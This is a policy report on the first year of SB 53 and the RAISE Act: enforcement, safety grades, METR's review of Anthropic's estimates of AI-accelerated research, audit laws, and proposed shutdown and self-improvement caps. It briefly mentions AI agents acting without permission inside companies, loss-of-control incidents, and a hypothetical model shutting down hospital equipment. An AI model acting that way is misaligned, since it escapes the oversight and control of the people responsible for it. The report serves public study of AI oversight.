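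Others have made similar claims. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June, alleging that it released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe. A few days before Bonta's suit, four advocacy groups prepared a single case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems and that a court must stop them. Private groups can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property because of the conduct, a requirement that advocacy groups may struggle to meet.

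### Whether California has enforced SB 53

As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that any company had paid a penalty under SB 53. Bonta's suit asks for civil penalties, but the laws listed on its title page predate SB 53.

The suit could still lead a court to interpret SB 53. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a violation of almost any other law can count as an "unlawful" practice, so Bonta could use a violation of SB 53 to support his case. Two of his accusations, that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own policies, closely resemble violations that SB 53 describes, though an internal policy counts under SB 53 only if it is part of the company's published framework.

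Bonta acted much faster against xAI in January. News reports had described people using its Grok model to make sexual images of real women and children without their consent. Bonta announced an investigation and, later the same week, sent the company a letter demanding that it stop. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026), he gave xAI five days to confirm what it was doing about the problem. The letter cited the Unfair Competition Law, a civil law on sexual deepfakes, and criminal laws, including those on child sexual abuse material.

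By comparison, the lawsuit came almost four months after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, and no result has been announced in the ten months since the first Midas Project complaint. This exaggerates the difference, because a letter is much easier to prepare than a lawsuit, and the letter to xAI did not settle the matter. A month later, Bonta was still seeking confirmation that the conduct had stopped, and he said xAI still let paying subscribers generate some sexualized content.

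A violation is also harder to establish under an SB 53 framework than under the laws against the Grok images. Anyone could see the images, and those laws did not depend on what xAI had promised. To enforce a framework, the Attorney General must interpret the company's own wording and then find out what happened inside the company. If his account of OpenAI's response to the subpoenas is accurate, finding out can take a long time.

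### The $1 million cap

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation equals about 17.5 hours of revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, and about 53 minutes for a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue.

The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted each of the three releases in the September complaint as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million. If it counted each of the 12 missing tiers separately, the maximum would be $12 million, or 0.12% of $10 billion in revenue. A developer with that much revenue could gain more by releasing a model a day earlier than it would lose from the maximum penalty for one violation, so the penalty alone gives it little reason to delay a release until a missing safeguard is ready.

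## Outside assessments of whether compliance is substantive

No court or state agency has publicly ruled on whether any company's compliance with SB 53 is substantive. The best evidence so far comes from nonprofits and think tanks, which have graded companies' published documents, compared one company's claims with its internal data, and examined the law's design. None of these assessments is equivalent to an audit. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described outside checks on whether developers follow their frameworks as limited, partly because most frameworks were recent, public information was scarce, and there were no standardized external audits.

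### Grades in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the latest edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Five of the companies are American, three are Chinese (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai) and one is French (Mistral).

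The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June from public documents and from a survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Each expert then gave letter grades in his or her areas of expertise and decided how to weight each indicator. The institute averaged the results. The table shows the American companies' overall grades and their grades in the four areas closest to the duties in SB 53.

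| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| Overall, summer 2026 | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |
| Overall, winter 2025 | C+ | C+ | C | D | D |

The institute lists OpenAI's overall grade for 2026 as a C in its table but a C+ in one passage. The C is probably correct, because the company scored 2.28, just short of the 2.3 that a C+ is worth.

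The grades do not measure legal compliance. The institute gave the experts a summary of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as background and did not ask them to use it as a scoring guide. A company could therefore obey SB 53 in full and still get an F. The assessment covers steps that SB 53 does not require. The experts criticized every company for not running trials of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, and one indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

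Some of the findings bear on the law. The experts wrote that xAI's framework had no defined decision-maker and no advisory, audit or oversight body. SB 53 requires a framework to describe the internal governance that ensures staff carry out the framework's processes. If the experts were right, xAI's document may have been incomplete. xAI published a revised framework on 30 June, after the institute stopped collecting evidence.

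The four companies outside the United States had no safety framework. If any of them is a large frontier developer, it has violated the act. Alibaba's revenue is far above $500 million, but outsiders don't know whether it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

The institute also reported that OpenAI's external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". SB 53 doesn't require a company to finish external testing before its staff start using a model.

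### The weakened promises to pause

The finding that attracted the most attention was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with it, and KQED cited it in reporting on how SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack.

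One expert wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and that developers generally no longer required strict precautions when competitors didn't take similar ones. This gives each company a reason to wait for the others. The institute also noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify.

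This finding is better evidence of what SB 53 leaves companies free to do than of any violation by the four companies. Anthropic's promise was in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI made its change in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, before the law passed. The institute did not date Google DeepMind's change. Meta weakened its commitment in April 2026, in a document that SB 53 probably covered, but it announced the change in a changelog, and the law lets companies weaken their frameworks openly.

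### What document reviews can establish

The institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It also can't always distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little about good ones. xAI answered the survey for every earlier edition but not this one, so the missing response may account for some of the fall in its grade.

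The institute chose the panelists for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. One of them, Sneha Revanur, is the founder and president of Encode, which sponsored SB 53. Her connection to the law matters little for the grades, since the panel was not judging the law, but it would matter if someone used the index to argue that the law was working or needed strengthening.

SaferAI, another nonprofit, rates companies' frameworks in more depth and last updated its ratings in July 2026. The institute borrowed SaferAI's four criteria for its own framework grades:

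- how systematically the company identifies risks
- whether it turns its tolerance for risk into measurable thresholds
- how thoroughly it plans to reduce the risks
- who is responsible for them.

No published study appears to score the frameworks against the ten matters listed in SB 53. Zhu came closest, but measured how companies revised their commitments, not whether the documents met the legal requirements. A score against the act would be less demanding than SaferAI's ratings. OpenAI's "holistic judgment" of whether a risk is acceptable would probably satisfy the act, which requires only that the company describe its approach. It would score badly on SaferAI's second criterion because nobody outside the company can measure it.

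Even a perfect score for a company's documents would not show whether the company follows them. The Midas Project's complaints against OpenAI went further by comparing the company's framework with its system cards, but OpenAI wrote both.

### How METR got inside Anthropic

Reviewers need internal data to judge whether a company describes its risks accurately. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, obtained an unusually large amount of this data from Anthropic in the second half of 2026.

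The subject was Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*. Anthropic publishes these reports under its voluntary policy, not because SB 53 requires them. One section covers the risk that AI will automate AI research and development. If each model helps build the next, capabilities could improve faster than the company can test them or adapt its safeguards.

METR (2026) had criticized the same section of Anthropic's previous report, from February, for not adequately supporting its conclusion about the risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) added that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. The dispute over the August report was about this possibility.

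METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the new assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and read a private version of the risk report. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's account of its access, which also lists data on training, computing power and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, along with forecasts for a future model.

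*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that Anthropic could refuse individual requests and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could also redact any information that was not already public. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the missing material.

METR reviewed a different section of the same report under quite different terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

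### The difference between the public and private reports

Anthropic wrote in the public report that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) relayed this statement to investors. Anthropic was less certain in the private version. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate was just below a factor of two, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

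METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. It suggested that describing the result as roughly two would have been more informative than describing it as less than two.

The number matters because Anthropic had made it a threshold in the July version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

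METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026) was more cautious. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

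### METR's own estimate for October

METR also estimated how fast Anthropic was improving its models by October. Most of the team concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if it was as little as 1.3 times or as much as 3 times as fast.

Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In METR's main analysis, this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

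The October estimate does not prove that the August statement was wrong, because it describes a later date and measures progress from all causes, while the August statement was about the effect of AI. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate, which is less than double. But there are other ways to attribute the increase, and Anthropic's threshold concerns overall progress, so an AI contribution of this size could be enough to meet it.

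Readers can't check most of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, who oversees Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary.

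The scores of unreleased models were especially important because, as Mowshowitz points out, someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the underlying rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump. SB 53 does not require transparency reports on unreleased models, so the act would not have made these scores public.

### Whether Anthropic's statement could violate SB 53

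SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk in any document, even a voluntary one, so the August report could fall under the ban. The best argument against Anthropic is that it privately thought it might have passed a factor of two and left this out of the public version.

The Attorney General would still have a weak case. The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, and the difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the measurement's uncertainty. He would also have to show that the omission was material, even though METR agreed that the risk was low. And he would have to show that a statement about the speed of research was a statement about catastrophic risk, which the act limits to a few kinds of incident. The act also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and Anthropic could point to its private comment that its estimate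 was probably too high.

The legally binding Frontier Compliance Framework has its own threshold for automated research, and Anthropic did not update the framework to match its voluntary policy until 24 July, nine days after the date METR used. METR's finding about the early warning threshold therefore does not show that Anthropic crossed the legal threshold or skipped any step the framework required.

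METR's work is still relevant to how much the public should trust companies' statements under the law. Although Anthropic invited outsiders in and gave them a report that contradicted its public confidence, the public version was more definite than the company's own view. Readers have no comparable check on developers that have not opened their records.

### Reviewers' access and ties to companies

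SB 53 gives outside reviewers no right to see a company's data, so assessments like METR's depend on companies inviting them in. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that looked at whether AI agents used inside the companies could act without permission. xAI, which got the lowest grade of the five American companies in the AI Safety Index, did not take part.

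Anthropic could also have faced an outside review that it did not choose. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust that helps govern the company had the power to order one for the August report but had not done so.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, but it did accept free tokens (credits for using the company's models), mostly for analyzing data. METR discloses on its website that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also given it access and tokens. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used $400,000 worth of tokens, which OpenAI paid for. METR also has a link to the state through its membership in the California Cybersecurity Task Force.

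METR's need for access probably threatens its independence more than the free tokens do. A company that dislikes a review can decline the next one, and METR has no other way to see the same data. METR criticized Anthropic in both May and November, which is some evidence that the risk of losing access has not silenced it.

### The Carnegie and American Enterprise Institute reports

Think tanks have mostly asked whether the law is well designed. *Trust but Verify*, the November 2026 report by Singer and colleagues, is a guide to putting SB 53 into practice and does not grade companies. It concludes that the act is a critical first step but should not be the last. It recommends that California build up the organizations that can evaluate AI systems, and that the state prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, the danger at issue in METR's review.

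The report's title comes from an approach first set out in the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. Newsom commissioned that report in 2024 after vetoing SB 1047, and SB 53 draws extensively on it, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

A year earlier, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. ARI predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

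The first year has gone largely as ARI predicted. The Midas Project found the alleged violations by reading public documents, and METR saw internal evidence because Anthropic let it. Cal OES receives confidential filings, but the act gives it no power to inspect a company. Attorney General Rob Bonta's subpoena of OpenAI shows that the state can demand internal records, but it followed a widely reported attack. Singer and colleagues call for a "robust verification ecosystem", which suggests that they also see checking as the less developed half of the approach.

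In October, the American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank, published an assessment by John Bailey, who considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. That pace is a good reason not to write specific tests into a statute, but a weaker reason to leave companies' disclosures unchecked, because a law can require an independent reviewer to examine a company's evidence without dictating which tests the company runs.

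Three people who worked on the Carnegie report have since joined organizations with a stake in the law. The report discloses that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its writers, is now at Anthropic, and that Dean Ball, a member of its advisory group, is now at OpenAI. Another writer, Michael Chen, joined Cal OES. All three finished their work on the report before moving, and its call for stronger verification would not obviously benefit the companies. But its advice on how the state should regulate AI companies comes partly from people who now work for one or the other.

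### Whether disclosure is now regular and enforceable

Supporters of SB 53 can point out that before 2026, no law of this kind would have penalized OpenAI for leaving out its promised risk tiers, whereas the omission is now the basis of a complaint that could lead to a penalty. The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but the overlap makes it hard to say how much of the improvement was due to California.

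The index gives less reason to think that safety practices improved along with the paperwork. SB 53 took effect between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions. From one edition to the other, Meta's overall grade rose, OpenAI's and xAI's fell, and the other two stayed the same. The comparison is rough because the institute added two indicators and a new panel member. But if the law had produced a large improvement in its first five months, these grades would probably have reflected it.

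Some of the most informative disclosures were also voluntary. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic's 186-page August report revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that the company did not have to disclose. METR would have had much less to dispute if a company had published only what SB 53 requires.

### Whether companies still set their own tests

Soon after California's law passed, Singer and Phillips-Robins noted in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (2025) that the law sets no standards for a framework's content. Predictably, the experts on the index panel found that companies rarely state their thresholds in numbers, so the public can't tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards.

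Anthropic's threshold for research speed is one of the exceptions, but a number does not solve the problem by itself. Anthropic chose the factor of two, revised the threshold in July, and made the first estimate of whether it had crossed the threshold. METR's results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, so whoever picks the method can largely determine whether Anthropic appears to have crossed it.

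Publishing the number still made Anthropic easier to hold to account, because it allowed METR to argue that the company had plausibly crossed its threshold. Nobody could make the same argument about xAI, whose June framework bases decisions on "acceptable" risk but never defines it.

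## California's plans for independent audits and wider reporting

Under SB 53, companies write their own safety rules and decide which outsiders may check them. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors and ordered a state agency to carry them out early. In November, his administration recommended mandatory audits, state safety standards and emergency powers. By early December, none of these steps had given frontier developers any new duties related to catastrophic risk.

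| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| State-designated independent verification organizations | Law (SB 813) | Agency publishes criteria by 1 May 2027 |
| Registry and standards for AI auditors | Law (AB 1405) | Agency prepares by 1 December 2027; auditors must register from 2029 |
| Earlier deadlines for both laws | Ordered (Executive Order N-9-26) | Agency meets them |
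| State-set baseline safety standards | Recommended | New statute |
| Mandatory independent verification | Recommended | New statute |
| Emergency shutdown authority | Recommended | New statute |
| Wider incident reporting | Recommended | Amendment of SB 53 |
| Power to cap AI that designs its successors | Recommended | New statute |

### SB 813 and the verification organizations

Newsom signed SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, on 9 September. It puts the Government Operations Agency, which includes the state's Department of Technology, in charge of designating independent verification organizations, which are private auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its application requirements and criteria, along with procedures for suspending or removing an organization.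 It must consider an applicant's technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses.

The act imposes no requirements on developers and states that no company has to hire a verification organization or undergo an audit to develop, deploy or operate an AI system in California. It also gives verification organizations no right to enter a company or see its data, so a reviewer such as METR would still need the company's permission.

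A verification organization may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. But a company that dislikes the findings can still hire a different organization the following year, which gives organizations that want repeat business an incentive to avoid findings the company would dislike.

Companies have one legal reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues a developer over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Suppose a hospital sues a developer whose model shut down its equipment. The developer could cite a recent audit as evidence that it was careful, and the hospital could argue that the audit missed the problem. It is unclear which standards would count, because the act directs the agency to identify existing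 standards but does not require it to write new ones.

According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the original bill would have required courts to presume that a developer had exercised reasonable care if a state-approved body had certified its model, unless the person suing proved otherwise. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis that the bill's sponsor, the nonprofit Fathom, hoped to become one of those certifying bodies. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California opposed that version. Later drafts dropped the presumption and proposed a new state commission on AI safety, but the Legislature removed the commission before passing the bill.

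Under the final act, each verification organization must report every year to the agency and the Legislature, but only on its methods, governance, funding and any changes to its application. It does not have to report what it found at any company, so the act will give the public little information about particular companies.

### AB 1405 and the auditor registry

AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a mandatory registry for AI auditors starting in 2029, with standards for independence and reporting, according to Moses (2026) in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, a LessWrong post. Like SB 813, it does not require developers to undergo audits.

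In November, the Governor of California described the registry as covering auditors who assess whether AI systems comply with state law. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report might fall outside it, because Anthropic published that report under a voluntary policy. A firm that checked whether a company was following its SB 53 framework would more clearly have to register.

On 10 September, the day after he signed SB 813, Newsom signed SB 1119, which requires operators of companion chatbots to submit to independent child safety audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). California left audits voluntary for models that might contribute to a catastrophe.

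### Executive Order N-9-26

Nine days after signing SB 813, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), citing the summer's AI incidents and apparent attempts to use AI to make bioweapons. The order gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to finish the work that SB 813 had scheduled for the end of that year. It also sets a deadline of 1 December 2027 for a section of the Government Code that it cites only by number. That section appears to be the part of AB 1405 that the agency must carry out, since the Governor's office later confirmed that the order sped up both laws.

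The order can speed up the agency's work but cannot change a date set by statute. If Moses is right about AB 1405, auditors still have until 2029 to register. Verification organizations may not file their first annual reports until 12 months after designation, so even one designated on 1 May 2027 would not report before May 2028.

Newsom also asked the agency to study possible changes to state law and report back by 16 November. The order listed four ideas:

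- Large frontier developers would have to host verification organizations inside their laboratories for periodic audits and evaluations.
- Frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments would need independent verification, under standards that a verification organization considered adequate.
- Frontier models would need a "kill switch", and a verification organization would regularly check that it worked.
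- The definition of a critical safety incident would expand to include a range of loss-of-control incidents, including the recent ones.

Auditors inside the laboratories would address the problem of access most directly. A permanent auditor with a legal right to be there could ask for records before anything went wrong. But the auditor could also become too friendly with the staff, a familiar problem in bank supervision and financial auditing.

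Under the second idea, a private verifier decides which standards are adequate and the company chooses the verifier, so the company can look for one with easy standards. In November, the agency responded with a plan for the state to set minimum standards.

### The recommendations of 18 November

The Government Operations Agency's 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. The agency had consulted Cal OES and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. According to the Governor's announcement, the report recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment.

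State standards would change SB 53's basic design, under which a company can comply by making modest commitments and keeping them. A company could follow its own framework fully and still break the law if that framework fell short of the standards. Verification during training would also cover models used only by a company's own staff, for which SB 53 requires no transparency report.

SB 53 covers only a handful of companies, while thousands of California businesses build something with AI. A bill covering "all AI companies" would have to specify which standards apply to a small startup and which apply only to a company training the most powerful models.

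The report also recommends that heavy spending on AI research be enough to make a company a large frontier developer, whatever its revenue. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of frontier AI, welcomed this recommendation. A spending test could bring in fast-growing developers sooner than SB 53's revenue test does. By itself, it would not cover powerful models that took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

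For emergencies, the report recommends that companies prepare verified procedures for containing and shutting down their models, and that the state have authority to order an immediate shutdown. Newsom's administration thus recommended versions of the shutdown and audit requirements in SB 1047, which he had vetoed two years earlier.

A shutdown order is useful only if officials learn of the danger in time. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI would have reported the attack after it was over, although an auditor inside the company might have noticed the warning signs in June. An order would also do little about models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot switch off copies on other people's computers.

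The recommendation on incident reporting would address the clearest failure of SB 53's first year. If the Legislature adopted the change Newsom asked the agency to study, a company would have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face even though nobody was hurt. However, a loose definition of a reportable incident could lead companies to send Cal OES too many minor cases.

The report's most far-reaching recommendation, on recursive self-improvement, calls for transparency about automated AI research and for power to cap the development and use of AI that improves itself. The Governor's office describes the danger as a model designing its own successor "without human input". If a statute copied that phrase, a company might avoid the cap by having an employee approve each step, even if AI did nearly all the work. A cap based on the speed of progress would close that loophole, but speed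 is hard to measure, as METR's widely varying estimates for Anthropic showed.

None of these recommendations binds a company yet. The Governor can tell agencies to prepare, but new duties for developers generally have to come from the Legislature. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident is in the statute, so Cal OES cannot widen it on its own. The Legislature would also have to override the provision of SB 813 that makes audits voluntary in order to require them.

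### Reactions to the report

The next day, the Governor's office published *What they are saying* (Governor of California, 2026), a page of favorable comments. The page shows what supporters liked, but Newsom's staff chose the comments, so it can't be used to judge how much opposition the proposals will face.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the report "excellent" and said he had expected the kill switch proposal to be silly but found its discussion of emergency powers useful. He thought the incident reporting section was close to what he would have recommended, though much would depend on a bill's wording. He described the section on self-improvement as a ban, which would go further than the Governor's office's announcement of a power to set a cap. Bullock was encouraged that the report leaves the Legislature to decide who selects and pays the auditors, but this is probably the most important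 open question about their independence. If the state assigned auditors and collected the fees, a company could not replace one that criticized it.

Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, praised the proposals to require embedded evaluators and to let the state order corrective action. Andrew Freedman of Fathom called the report a "full-throated endorsement" of verification organizations. Fathom sponsored SB 813 and once hoped to become a certifier, so it could benefit if verification became mandatory.

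The companies' positions are less clear. OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, but it did so before the proposals for a shutdown power and a cap on self-improvement. Moses wrote that AI laboratories tend to oppose giving the government power to shut down their models, although he thought a well-written law setting safety requirements could win their support.

Another objection is that the state may require audits before anyone can do them well. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticized a federal proposal for relying on "methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist", including measures of recursive self-improvement and a pool of certified assessors. The think tank warned that building them would take years. California faces the same difficulty, since it has not yet published its criteria for verification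 organizations or designated any. AVERI has suggested that these organizations start by monitoring steps toward self-improvement, but the methods for measuring this are among the least developed.

Some people worried about AI think the approach is too weak. In a comment on Moses's post the day before the report came out, a LessWrong user called Raemon argued that the priority should be to slow down training, and that safety requirements would probably delay it only slightly.

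### Bills and the new governor in 2027

Newsom leaves office in January, so most of the proposals will depend on his successor, Xavier Becerra. In September, neither Becerra nor his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, would commit to firm AI safety policies, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026). By November, Becerra was governor-elect and called the report "a starting point that I will build on". He promised to move quickly with the Legislature on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority, but his list did not include a cap on self-improvement.

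On 1 December, Newsom said that four lawmakers, whom he did not name, had drafted bills based on the recommendations (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*). McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations. Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on pacing AI development, where a cap may fit better. Newsom also planned to issue another executive order the following week so that agencies could start preparing for laws he expected to pass within months.

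How soon any new law took effect would depend on how the Legislature passed it. Newsom would prefer a special session, but the new Legislature takes office on 7 December, and Wolffe thought Becerra was more likely to call one. She reported that laws passed in a special session could take effect immediately, but under the state constitution they normally take effect on the 91st day after the session ends. A law with an urgency clause would take effect sooner but needs a two-thirds vote.

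An ordinary bill that the Legislature passed in 2027 would usually take effect on 1 January 2028. That would leave SB 53's narrow reporting duty in place for another year, but it would give the Government Operations Agency eight months after its May deadline to designate the first verification organizations before any company had to use one.

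## How New York is setting up its frontier AI office

The amended RAISE Act gives rulemaking power to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office within the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates New York's banks and insurers. New York may therefore be able to use regulation to require some reporting beyond what California's SB 53 requires, while California would need a new statute to do so. DIGIT has opened registration and begun hiring. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no company has yet had to report an incident under it.

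### What the office can do

The act lets the office adopt rules "as needed" to carry out the law. The office "may consider" extra reporting or publication requirements if it determines that they would help safety and transparency, such as requirements covering information about what happened after a critical safety incident or copies of companies' frameworks.

The phrase "may consider" probably lets DIGIT impose new requirements, because it appears in the section on rulemaking authority and an office doesn't need permission to study a rule. A company could still argue that the phrase allows only study. The power covers only reporting and publication, so DIGIT probably couldn't use it to require a safety test or block a release. The act sets no deadline for any rules, and its duties begin on 1 January even if DIGIT hasn't written any.

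A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. This resembles a license, but the act gives the office no grounds for rejecting a complete statement. The statement must give:

- the company's name and any other names it uses
- the addresses of its headquarters and its New York offices
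- its main owners
- three people who can answer the government's questions.

A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the past five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more, so a developer that goes public could then disclose far less to DIGIT. Companies must file again every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model gets a new owner. DIGIT must publish a list of the companies that have filed.

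DIGIT's daily fine for not filing the statement would total $365,000 over a full year. The Attorney General could probably seek up to $1 million more, because the statement is a document the act requires companies to send.

DFS can charge large frontier developers "pro rata shares" of the cost of administering the RAISE Act. The act does not specify how to calculate the shares. If the work cost $3 million a year and six companies registered, equal shares would be $500,000 each, but if shares were based on revenue, the largest companies would pay most of the bill. In California, Cal OES had to request money from the state budget for its SB 53 work.

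DIGIT will have to keep those costs separate from its other spending, because Governor Kathy Hochul gave it a wider mission. When she proposed the office in January, the Business Council of New York State's *2026 State of the State Summary* (2026) described it as a central authority for digital safety and technological governance. The industry group Tech:NYC (2026) welcomed the proposal, saying it would give businesses a clear and consistent framework.

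The office can also use its yearly report, first due in 2028, to recommend changes to the act.

### Progress by early December 2026

DFS has enforced cybersecurity rules for almost a decade, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) suggested that it may try to take a similar lead on AI. Its cybersecurity experience is useful for judging reports about hacking, but DFS will need help with those about biological and chemical weapons, as will the cybersecurity center that receives California's reports.

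On 21 September, Hochul announced Marc Gilman as DIGIT's first full-time employee and its deputy director for the RAISE Act. Gilman is a technology lawyer who teaches compliance at Fordham Law and was head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). His background suits the job of getting companies to file complete documents on time, but checking the documents' claims about a model will take other skills.

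DFS employees who know technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already working on the act, and more full-time staff were due to join DIGIT within weeks or months, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026). The state's information technology and homeland security agencies are also helping. WRFA, a local radio station, gave no headcount or budget. Only registration started in November, although the station told listeners that developers would also have to follow the guidelines then.

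DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and large frontier developers must register by 1 January. A company near the $500 million revenue threshold will have little time to determine whether it must register, because its status on 1 January depends on its revenue for 2026, a year that ends the day before.

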